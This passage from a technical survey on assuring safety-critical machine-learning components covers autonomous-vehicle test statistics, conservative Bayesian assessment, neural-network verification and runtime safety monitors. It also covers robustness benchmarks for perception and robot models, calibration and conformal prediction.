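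An adaptive attacker also breaks the independence assumption by repeating any input that works, which is much harder to model. Thousands of error-free entries by ordinary staff are no evidence of how the system would handle an intruder wearing a printed pattern.

Distribution shift means that a component is used in different conditions from those it was tested in. Engineers describe use by an operational profile, which lists the situations a component will meet and how often each occurs. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all uses and the component fails in it with probability pᵢ, the overall failure probability is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog. In a city where 1% of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 0.2% of people. In a city where 10% do, the same detector misses about 1.1%. A test in the first city would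 therefore underestimate the miss rate in the second by a factor of more than five.

Software updates break the last assumption because, strictly speaking, each new version starts again with no test miles. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does. This is a particular worry for learned components, because retraining can change millions of parameters at once. Extra training on images of crouching technicians might make the detector worse at recognising standing people. Companies that test on public roads keep improving their software, so the miles they report usually come from several versions.

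### Conservative Bayesian inference

Because it takes so much testing to demonstrate a low failure rate, several researchers have tried to use other evidence as well, such as design reviews and earlier simulations. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can justify in every detail.

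Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot go. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim. For a clean test, the worst prior puts all the belief in a good system exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The resulting confidence is:

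θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε). Zhao and colleagues took the 2013 death rate for human drivers as p and one-hundredth of that rate as ε. An assessor who began 90% confident that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, and one who began 10% confident would need 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who began 95% confident would need no test miles, and one who began with even odds would need 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure.

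The reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior, and the method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated. If the 90% is too high, the final confidence is too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without using machine learning. This is reasonable if the subsystem can detect danger by itself, but less so if it depends on the same learned perception as the rest of the car. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower rate.

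A death during testing greatly increases the number of miles a conservative assessor needs. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who treated all rates as equally likely beforehand would need 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 3.88 billion. The conservative requirement is larger because, after a death, the worst prior places the good car at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, and a death is almost impossible for such a car. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

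The method can also carry evidence over to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, that version needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The requirement is higher because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but has only 80% confidence that the new one is no more dangerous than the old.

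Poor records can make even a cautious assessment too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a runtime monitor that either approves a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference until the monitor fails. After one failure, an assessor whose log records only "failure" can return to 95% confidence after enough clean runs. But if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor has assumed a lower bound only on the total failure rate, that assumption leaves open the possibility that a good monitor might never raise false alarms. In the worst case, the false alarm therefore proves that the monitor is bad, and no number of clean runs can restore confidence.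 An assessor with the less detailed log would miss this problem. The paper shows that the assessor can avoid this outcome by justifying a separate lower bound for each type of failure.

### Estimating performance by situation

Another approach is to divide the operating domain into regions and estimate reliability in each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did this for an object detector on a public set of driving images, sorted by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people both in the whole set and on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Starting from a neutral prior, they estimated the detection rate in that last condition at 25%, with wide uncertainty.

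This weakness is hard to see in the overall figure because there are so few foggy cases. Even 22 detections out of 22 would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 13%, by the formula behind the 3/p rule. Herd and colleagues also counted each person as a separate trial, although several people can appear in the same image, so the evidence may be weaker still.

Dividing the domain more finely makes the shortage worse. Ten conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, produce 1,024 situations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each one would take about 306,000 clean trials, compared with 299 for the domain as a whole. Engineers can accept a higher failure rate in rare situations and still meet an overall target, but people in those situations then bear more of the risk, as the crouching technician did.

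The approach assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation and that the system can identify which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as foggy, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved, although its actual performance in fog had not.

An analyst can pool evidence from similar situations to estimate the failure rate in each. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four US cities to estimate crash rates by city, allowing for software version. The model gave each city's own record between 12% and 46% of the weight and drew the rest from the overall pattern. It predicted crashes in a city left out of the data much better than a model that shared no evidence between cities. Jang also tried to learn which cities resemble one another, but calculated that detecting the benefit would take about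 twelve cities. Pooling assumes that the cities are alike in the respects that matter, and data from four cities can barely test that assumption.

### Rare-event simulation

Engineers can use simulation to produce dangerous situations deliberately. Making these situations more common would, by itself, inflate the estimated failure rate, so engineers correct for it with importance sampling. They draw scenarios from a distribution q that makes dangerous ones more likely, instead of from the real operational profile f, and weight each failure by f/q. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

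Suppose a child runs out from behind a van on an icy road in one trip in a million, and the car hits the child in one such case in ten. The risk is 10⁻⁷ per trip, so ordinary simulation would need ten million trips, on average, to produce one collision. If engineers put the scenario into half their runs, 1,000 runs would produce about 50 collisions. Each collision is weighted by the scenario's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated risk is then 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, which gives the correct value of 10⁻⁷ per trip.

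The calculation saves a huge amount of simulation, but it requires knowing how often the scenario really occurs. If the true frequency is one in 100,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The simulated car must also fail when the real one would, which is hard to ensure for a perception model processing artificial images. And q has to cover every kind of dangerous scenario. If the engineers never thought of the van, the estimate will omit collisions behind it without looking any less precise.

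Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubts then concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty in judging results on real roads. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, someone still has to work out whether there would have been one without the braking, usually with a separate simulation.

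### Near misses and other surrogates

Measuring events that are more common than deaths takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for reported crashes. Near misses, such as hard braking to avoid a pedestrian, are even more common.

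To draw a conclusion about deaths from a more common event, such as crashes, an analyst has to assume a stable ratio between the two. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had about 174 reported crashes for each death. An automated car might have a lower crash rate but a higher death rate if it avoided most low-speed collisions but failed to detect pedestrians on unlit roads. Establishing the ratio for automated cars would require counting deaths, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

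Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system, are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme, but warn against extrapolating it to support a safety claim. The number can fall because the software has improved, but also because the company has moved to easier roads or its drivers have come to trust the car too much.

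## Mathematical proof: what can be guaranteed about a neural network

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, however rare, including the one an attacker would pick, whereas a test covers only the inputs the tester tries. A proof therefore doesn't need the independent trials or the operational profile that the 3/p rule relies on. However, someone has to specify exactly which inputs and outputs the proof covers.

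Most often, researchers try to prove that a network is robust close to a given input x. For an image classifier f that returns a label, the property is:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f(x′) = f(x)

Here i indexes the pixel values, and ε is the largest change allowed to each one. The general form replaces the region around x with any set of inputs, and "the same label" with any safe set of outputs.

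Even a small ε allows far too many images to test. If ε is 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale of 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, which gives more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images. But a trained network performs fixed arithmetic, so a program can run the calculation on whole ranges of values instead of single images.

### How the bounds work

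A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a toy network with one input x and two identical neurons, the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each ReLU(x), and subtracting the two ranges puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are true but useless, because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. A program that keeps each neuron as a formula in x can use the fact that ReLU(x) = x between 0 and 1, which gives y = x − x = 0.

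Formulas alone are not enough if x can range from −1 to 1, because ReLU(x) bends at zero. Verification tools enclose the function between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower one can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. If a tool bounds the two neurons separately, its upper bound on y is (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0, this can be as high as 1. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound falls to ½. The strongest current tools search for good slopes automatically.

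Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining error. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, and if x is positive, both output x. In either case y = 0, which completes the proof.

Every neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. A tool can split the input range instead. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces narrows the interval bound in the toy example to ±0.1. Splitting each of five inputs this way makes 100,000 boxes, which is manageable, but splitting 3,072 pixel values makes 10³⁰⁷², which is too many to check. Larger networks also tend to have more undecided neurons, and the bounds get looser with each layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

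### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Katz and colleagues worked on a problem from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes measurements of a nearby "intruder" aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds.

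Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a bad advisory in an encounter they had not simulated. Checking every possible case separately was also impractical, because there were 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, of them.

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It can temporarily break the ReLU relationship between a neuron's input and output, then repair it later. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

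The solver proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after more than four and a half days of computing in total.

A third property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slower intruder, failed on 35 networks. On inspection, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The solver had correctly found violations of a property that was wrongly specified.

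### The 2026 verification competition

Verification tools have improved quickly since then. Researchers compare them in a yearly contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 cases, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. Three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

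The main track had 3,373 cases on 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 cases with no recorded errors.

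The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks, as the winner's results show:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases settled | Of these, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Power-flow predictions for a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 | 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
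| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its cases allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers are far smaller, but their internal operations are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. The most worrying result for carmakers is on traffic signs, where no tool proved a single case and the winner found, in 36 cases, a slightly altered sign that the network misread.

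Designers choose the cases to be challenging, so these shares do not show how much of a network's ordinary input a tool can certify. Ladner and colleagues also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool proves the robustness property. The networks were specially trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for ε = 2/255. For ε = 8/255, a network of the same design labelled only 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Training for robustness over a wider region lowers ordinary accuracy, which is a serious drawback for a pedestrian detector.

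The National Academies judged that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. The latest contest does not overturn that judgment, because its object-detection benchmark uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels and a version of the well-known detector YOLO in which a much smaller network replaces most of the original.

Proofs from these tools also deserve some caution. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a tool that reports "proved" usually provides no evidence that is as easy to check. One entrant reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, although it came tenth overall and recorded ten errors on other benchmarks. Its answers may be right, but the organisers could only have caught a false proof if another tool had found a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly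 all the cases known to have one. Another tool recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples across the main track. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding also limits what a proof can guarantee. Many verification tools assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, so a network can behave differently from its mathematical description when two outputs are nearly tied. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore could not guarantee a correct result.

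### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size, because it uses only their outputs. The system makes many copies of the image x, adds different random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each pixel value.

Suppose the network gives the label "person" to noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is more than one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that "person" remains the most common label for every altered image within a distance

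R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the image a distance r, the probability of "person" can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), whatever the network does, and this stays above one half until r reaches R.

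The guarantee is probabilistic because p cannot be calculated exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from samples. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3/p rule. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "person", then p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certified radius is 0.69. With 10,000 copies, all classified as "person", it would rise only to 0.86. The remaining 5% is the chance that the estimate of p, and therefore the certified radius, is too high, not the share of attacks that succeed.

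A radius of 0.69 covers the whole image, so it allows only a small change in each value. If the change is spread evenly, each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 picture can change by about three steps out of 255, and each of the 150,528 values in a typical input to VGG-16 by less than half a step. The method also needs a lot of computation. A robot cell that checks ten images a second would need 10,000 network evaluations a second to certify each image with 1,000 copies. More noise allows a larger radius only as long as the network can still recognise people through it.

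### What a pixel distance leaves out

Each of these robustness proofs covers only one image and its close neighbours. The hazard in the robot cell is that the detector misses a person within reach, whatever their pose or the lighting, and few pictures of people are close neighbours in this sense. A correct proof about a photograph of a standing technician does not cover the same technician crouching. It may not even cover the same pose in slightly dimmer light. If a cloud makes the scene 10% darker, a pixel value of 200 drops by 20 steps, while an ε of 8/255 allows a change of only 8.

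Robustness to small pixel changes is still useful against an attacker who can make them, but experiments on how well real attacks work are needed to determine how much it matters. For ordinary errors, it is a poor substitute for the property engineers want. The National Academies make the same point about weather and other real shifts, which often do not correspond to any simple change in pixel values.

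One remedy is to describe the change with a few meaningful numbers. A second network, or a geometric model, turns a number such as the angle of a camera into an image, and the tool verifies this generator together with the original network for a whole range of angles. In the 2026 contest, several tools settled all 72 cases in which a generator slanted handwritten digits, and proved 64 of them. In another benchmark, a robot's camera moves through a room. The winner proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even with larger movements, such a proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. Experiments are still needed to test whether a detector responds to generated fog as it does to real fog.

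ACAS Xu is a more favourable case because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "the intruder is this close and straight ahead" as a range for each input. But those proofs cover one advisory at a time, and a series of advisories can lead to a collision even if each one satisfies its own rule. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks and the motion of the aircraft together, working backwards from unsafe states, and concluded that the prototype was unsafe. In one encounter it lists, the networks advise a weak right turn nine times in a row while the distance between the aircraft nearly halves, and only then advise a strong one.

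### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also leave the learned component unverified and prove properties of the system around it. In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by, and a switch transfers control to the simple one before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Lui Sha introduced this idea as the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex algorithm in Reluplex.

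The switch depends on a set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can always keep the system safe. At each step, the switch computes the state that the learned controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever action the network proposes. Zhao and colleagues suggested this kind of simple safety subsystem as grounds for confidence before road testing begins.

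For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup action is to brake. If the car travels at speed v, can slow down at a rate a and takes a time t to react, the switch has to trigger when the distance d to the obstacle falls to:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres.

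The guard also has to detect the obstacle from that far away. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric lidar algorithm without machine learning for this. Earlier work proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This condition limits how fast the car can travel. With hypothetical values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the guard is certain to detect a box half a metre high only within 20 metres, so the car in the example could travel at no more than about 46 km/h.

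### The cost of caution

A guard that detects only that something is nearby will often brake unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator by making the learned driver fail to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone crashed in all ten runs, and the earlier guard, Perception Simplex, prevented every crash. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the learned driver alone finished the route every time, but with the guard the car finished only one of ten runs because emergency braking stopped it in the others. The simulated road had no other traffic, so the test could not show whether such stops would cause rear-end collisions.

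The new design lets the guard use one output of the learned system, its estimate of where the lanes are. The guard still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the accelerator. The car then finished seven runs out of ten, still without a collision. A second change sends information about the obstacle from the guard to the learned planner, so the planner can try to find a safe path before the brakes come on. In a different simulator, this let the car finish 29 runs out of 39.

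Safety standards normally forbid a guard from relying on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues argue that a guard may borrow a machine-learned function if it is independent of the function being guarded, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They prove that, as long as lane detection is correct, the new design protects against missed obstacles just as well as the old one. They add that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway.

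The argument is weaker than it looks because, in their test system, one trained network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could therefore corrupt both at once, as dust did in the robot cell. If the network misses an obstacle and also places the car's lane too far to the left, the new guard may only release the accelerator where the old one would have braked. Their own formulas show that risk can rise when both functions fail. They accept this in exchange for fewer needless stops, but the merit of that trade-off depends on how often both functions fail together, which they did not measure.

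### When the guard's sensing is wrong

The proof for either guard assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car. Suppose the lidar in the earlier example reads five metres too far. When the reading falls to 26 metres and the guard triggers, the obstacle is only 21 metres away. The car hits it at about 28 km/h, even though the switching rule and the braking controller both work as proved. The car can also hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, even when every reading is accurate.

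A monitor that depends on the learned component's own output has a more basic weakness. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor for a pedestrian detector, which must report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, the detector failed this requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In 100 ordinary scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms.

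In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor detects wavering confidence or a pedestrian who suddenly disappears from the output, and a steady wrong label causes neither. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need a second, independent way to identify them.

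## Laboratory tests of reliability: unfamiliar inputs, degraded sensors and hardware faults

In a laboratory test, engineers change one condition, such as the light or the position of a camera, and measure how much worse the component performs. They can test rare conditions without waiting for them to occur, as well as conditions such as rain that are hard to express as a pixel distance. The tests in this section cover weather, dirt, unfamiliar objects and faulty chips, but not attacks.

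### Traffic signs in rain, dirt and darkness

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (*CURE-TSR*, 2017) trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 clear pictures of 14 types of road sign. They used video-effects software to add 12 kinds of degradation to the test pictures, including rain, snow, dirt on the lens, darkness and blur, each at five strengths. Severe blur or overexposure lowered accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening lowered it by only a few percent, because the researchers evened out the brightness of each picture before classifying it.

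*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 general-purpose video models on the same questions before and after degrading the footage. Simulated rain cut average accuracy from 72.0% to 63.2%, but obstructed glass caused the largest drop for every model.

Real night scenes are also much harder for detectors than digitally darkened images. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) trained a sign detector on daytime images from India and tested it on night scenes. It scored 5.3% on mAP@50, a measure that penalises both missed signs and false detections. Adding an equal number of night images to the training set raised the score to 91.8%. Given signs already cropped from the scene, the daytime model named 72% correctly, so its main difficulty was finding them. Darkness may not fully explain the low score,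 since the daytime images came from a different collection and probably from different cameras.

Tests on still images can also overstate a detector's performance. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran three detectors on the video recordings that the night images came from. The best scored 94.5% on the images but 65.7% on video. People who select still images tend to leave out the worst ones, and this collection had excluded frames with severe glare or blur. The real drop may be larger, because some of the training images may have come from the same recordings.

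Their own system, which combines evidence from successive frames, located and correctly named 75% of signs in dense city traffic, 69% in rain, 62% on unlit rural roads and only 37% in a video of unusual signs. It found the unusual signs almost as well as signs in rain but often misnamed them, and it had no label for some of them.

A better-equipped system performed well in bad weather. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, tested Qualcomm's combination of camera and lidar on more than 2,500 hours of driving. It missed 0.49% of signs overall, 0.34% in moderate rain against 0.52% in clear weather, and 0.17% at night against 0.67% by day. Signs reflect headlights strongly, which may help at night, and the researchers suggest that drivers slow down in rain, which gives the system more images of each sign.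 The night figure may be too low, because the people checking the results also find distant signs harder to see in the dark. The miss rate also doesn't include false alarms.

These results are consistent with the laboratory ones. Software that adds rain to a fixed picture isolates the effect of the rain but leaves out the slower driving. In terms of the operational profile, a laboratory test estimates pᵢ, the chance of failure in situation i, but not wᵢ, how often that situation occurs.

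Geography clearly affected performance even when the sensors were identical. When Lazar and colleagues trained their detector on data from 14 European countries, its average precision, a stricter measure related to mAP@50, was 0.55 on that collection and 0.38 on Qualcomm's, which covers more than 60 countries. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a stricter test for new regions, in which researchers remove all of a region's images from the training set and then test the model on images from that region.

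### Robots after a change of scene or gripper

Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Never Stop Learning*, tested a real robot arm that had learned from about 600,000 grasps. It normally picked up the test objects 86% of the time. Success fell to 31% under a halogen lamp, 47% with the gripper moved 10 cm sideways, and 50% on a checkerboard surface, where the arm often grasped at the edges of the squares. The researchers made each change more severe until performance suffered, so these drops are not typical. Household lamps and a 5 cm shift had made no difference.

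Retraining with 800 grasps under the new conditions raised success to 98% with the shifted gripper, but only to 63% in harsh light. After retraining with 50 grasps, success in harsh light was 16%, half the rate before retraining. Some of that variation is chance, since a success rate may be based on as few as 50 trials. Even so, a retrained component needs to be tested again.

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of them in simulation under seven kinds of change. Two later papers, *RoboSeed* (2026) and *CogACT2* (2026), applied the same test to newer models without training them on the changes. The success rates show how quickly the field has moved:

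| Model | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ (Fei and colleagues) | 16% | 7% | 80% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 60% | 37% | 86% |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 66% | 61% | 95% |
| *CogACT2* | 91% | 93% | 99.6% |

The first three all scored above 94% on the standard tasks, so those scores did not show the differences between them. Lighting and background now seem to be minor problems. *RoboLab* (2026) reports 90–100% success in simulation under large lighting changes, and *DexGraspVLA* (2025) reports about 91% for grasping with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or lighting.

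Robot control models still perform poorly with unfamiliar grippers. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026), no model succeeded in more than 30 of 120 attempts after researchers fitted an industrial gripper, although a scripted movement showed that each gripper could lift the object. Painting the grippers in the original's colours did not help. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports near-zero success for general-purpose models on five unfamiliar arms with different grippers, while its own controller averaged 80.2%. The controller uses the positions of objects relative to the gripper and receives no information about the arm's joints, so changing the arm alters its input less.

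*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram and colleagues, 2025) is a factory inspection benchmark with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects. Some of the test images are lit differently from the training images. The best methods averaged below 60% on a score for locating defects, although they had come close to the maximum on earlier collections.

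### Spurious correlation

A model can also score well by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. When Fei and colleagues changed a robot's instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", models tended to go for the soup anyway. The models had learned to associate the scene with a movement, and some performed almost as well on certain tasks with no instruction at all.

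*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the network ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without 93.1% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana University, it did so 81.5% of the time.

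About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, so an X-ray's source strongly predicted pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone would have scored about 0.86. Zech and colleagues also showed that a network could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

They then tested the explanation by changing the mix of training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both original institutions, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score on test images from those institutions rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Testing on more images from the original institutions would not have revealed this problem.

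### Calibration

A system could tolerate some of these errors if the component reported when it was unsure. Classifiers usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. A classifier is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, a fraction c are correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

To measure this, researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

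ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other terms are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. If a person detector gives 90% confidence on each of 1,000 images and is right on 800 of them, the gap for that bin is 10 percentage points.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 16.5% for a network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. They reduced it to 1.3% by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant, which they chose using separate data, made the network less confident without changing any of its answers. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Matthias Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the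 newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated.

Calibration tends to fail on degraded inputs, where it is most needed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images with increasing severity and found that calibration got worse along with accuracy. The constant that had calibrated networks on clean images did not solve the problem. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks generally worked best, but it requires running all of them.

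### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Engineers take n labelled examples that the model did not train on and score each by how little probability the model gave to the correct label:

sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold q. For a new input x, the system reports every label whose score is no higher than q:

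C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}, which gives P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score, and the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. The robot cell could stop the arm whenever "person" is in the set, even if "pallet" is more likely. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor one will produce large sets and stop the arm constantly.

The 95% coverage is an average over all inputs. If 98% of entries are ordinary and the sets cover 96% of those, overall coverage is still 95% even if the sets cover only 46% of the remaining 2%, the crouching technicians. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each group, but they must know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each.

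The proof also assumes that the new input and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift violates this assumption. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a robot-failure detector whose threshold, with α = 0.15, came only from simulated runs. The researchers then applied it to a real humanoid robot handling objects absent from those runs. The detector may work well there, but the conformal guarantee no longer applies, and the 24 real trials are too few to replace it.

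### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

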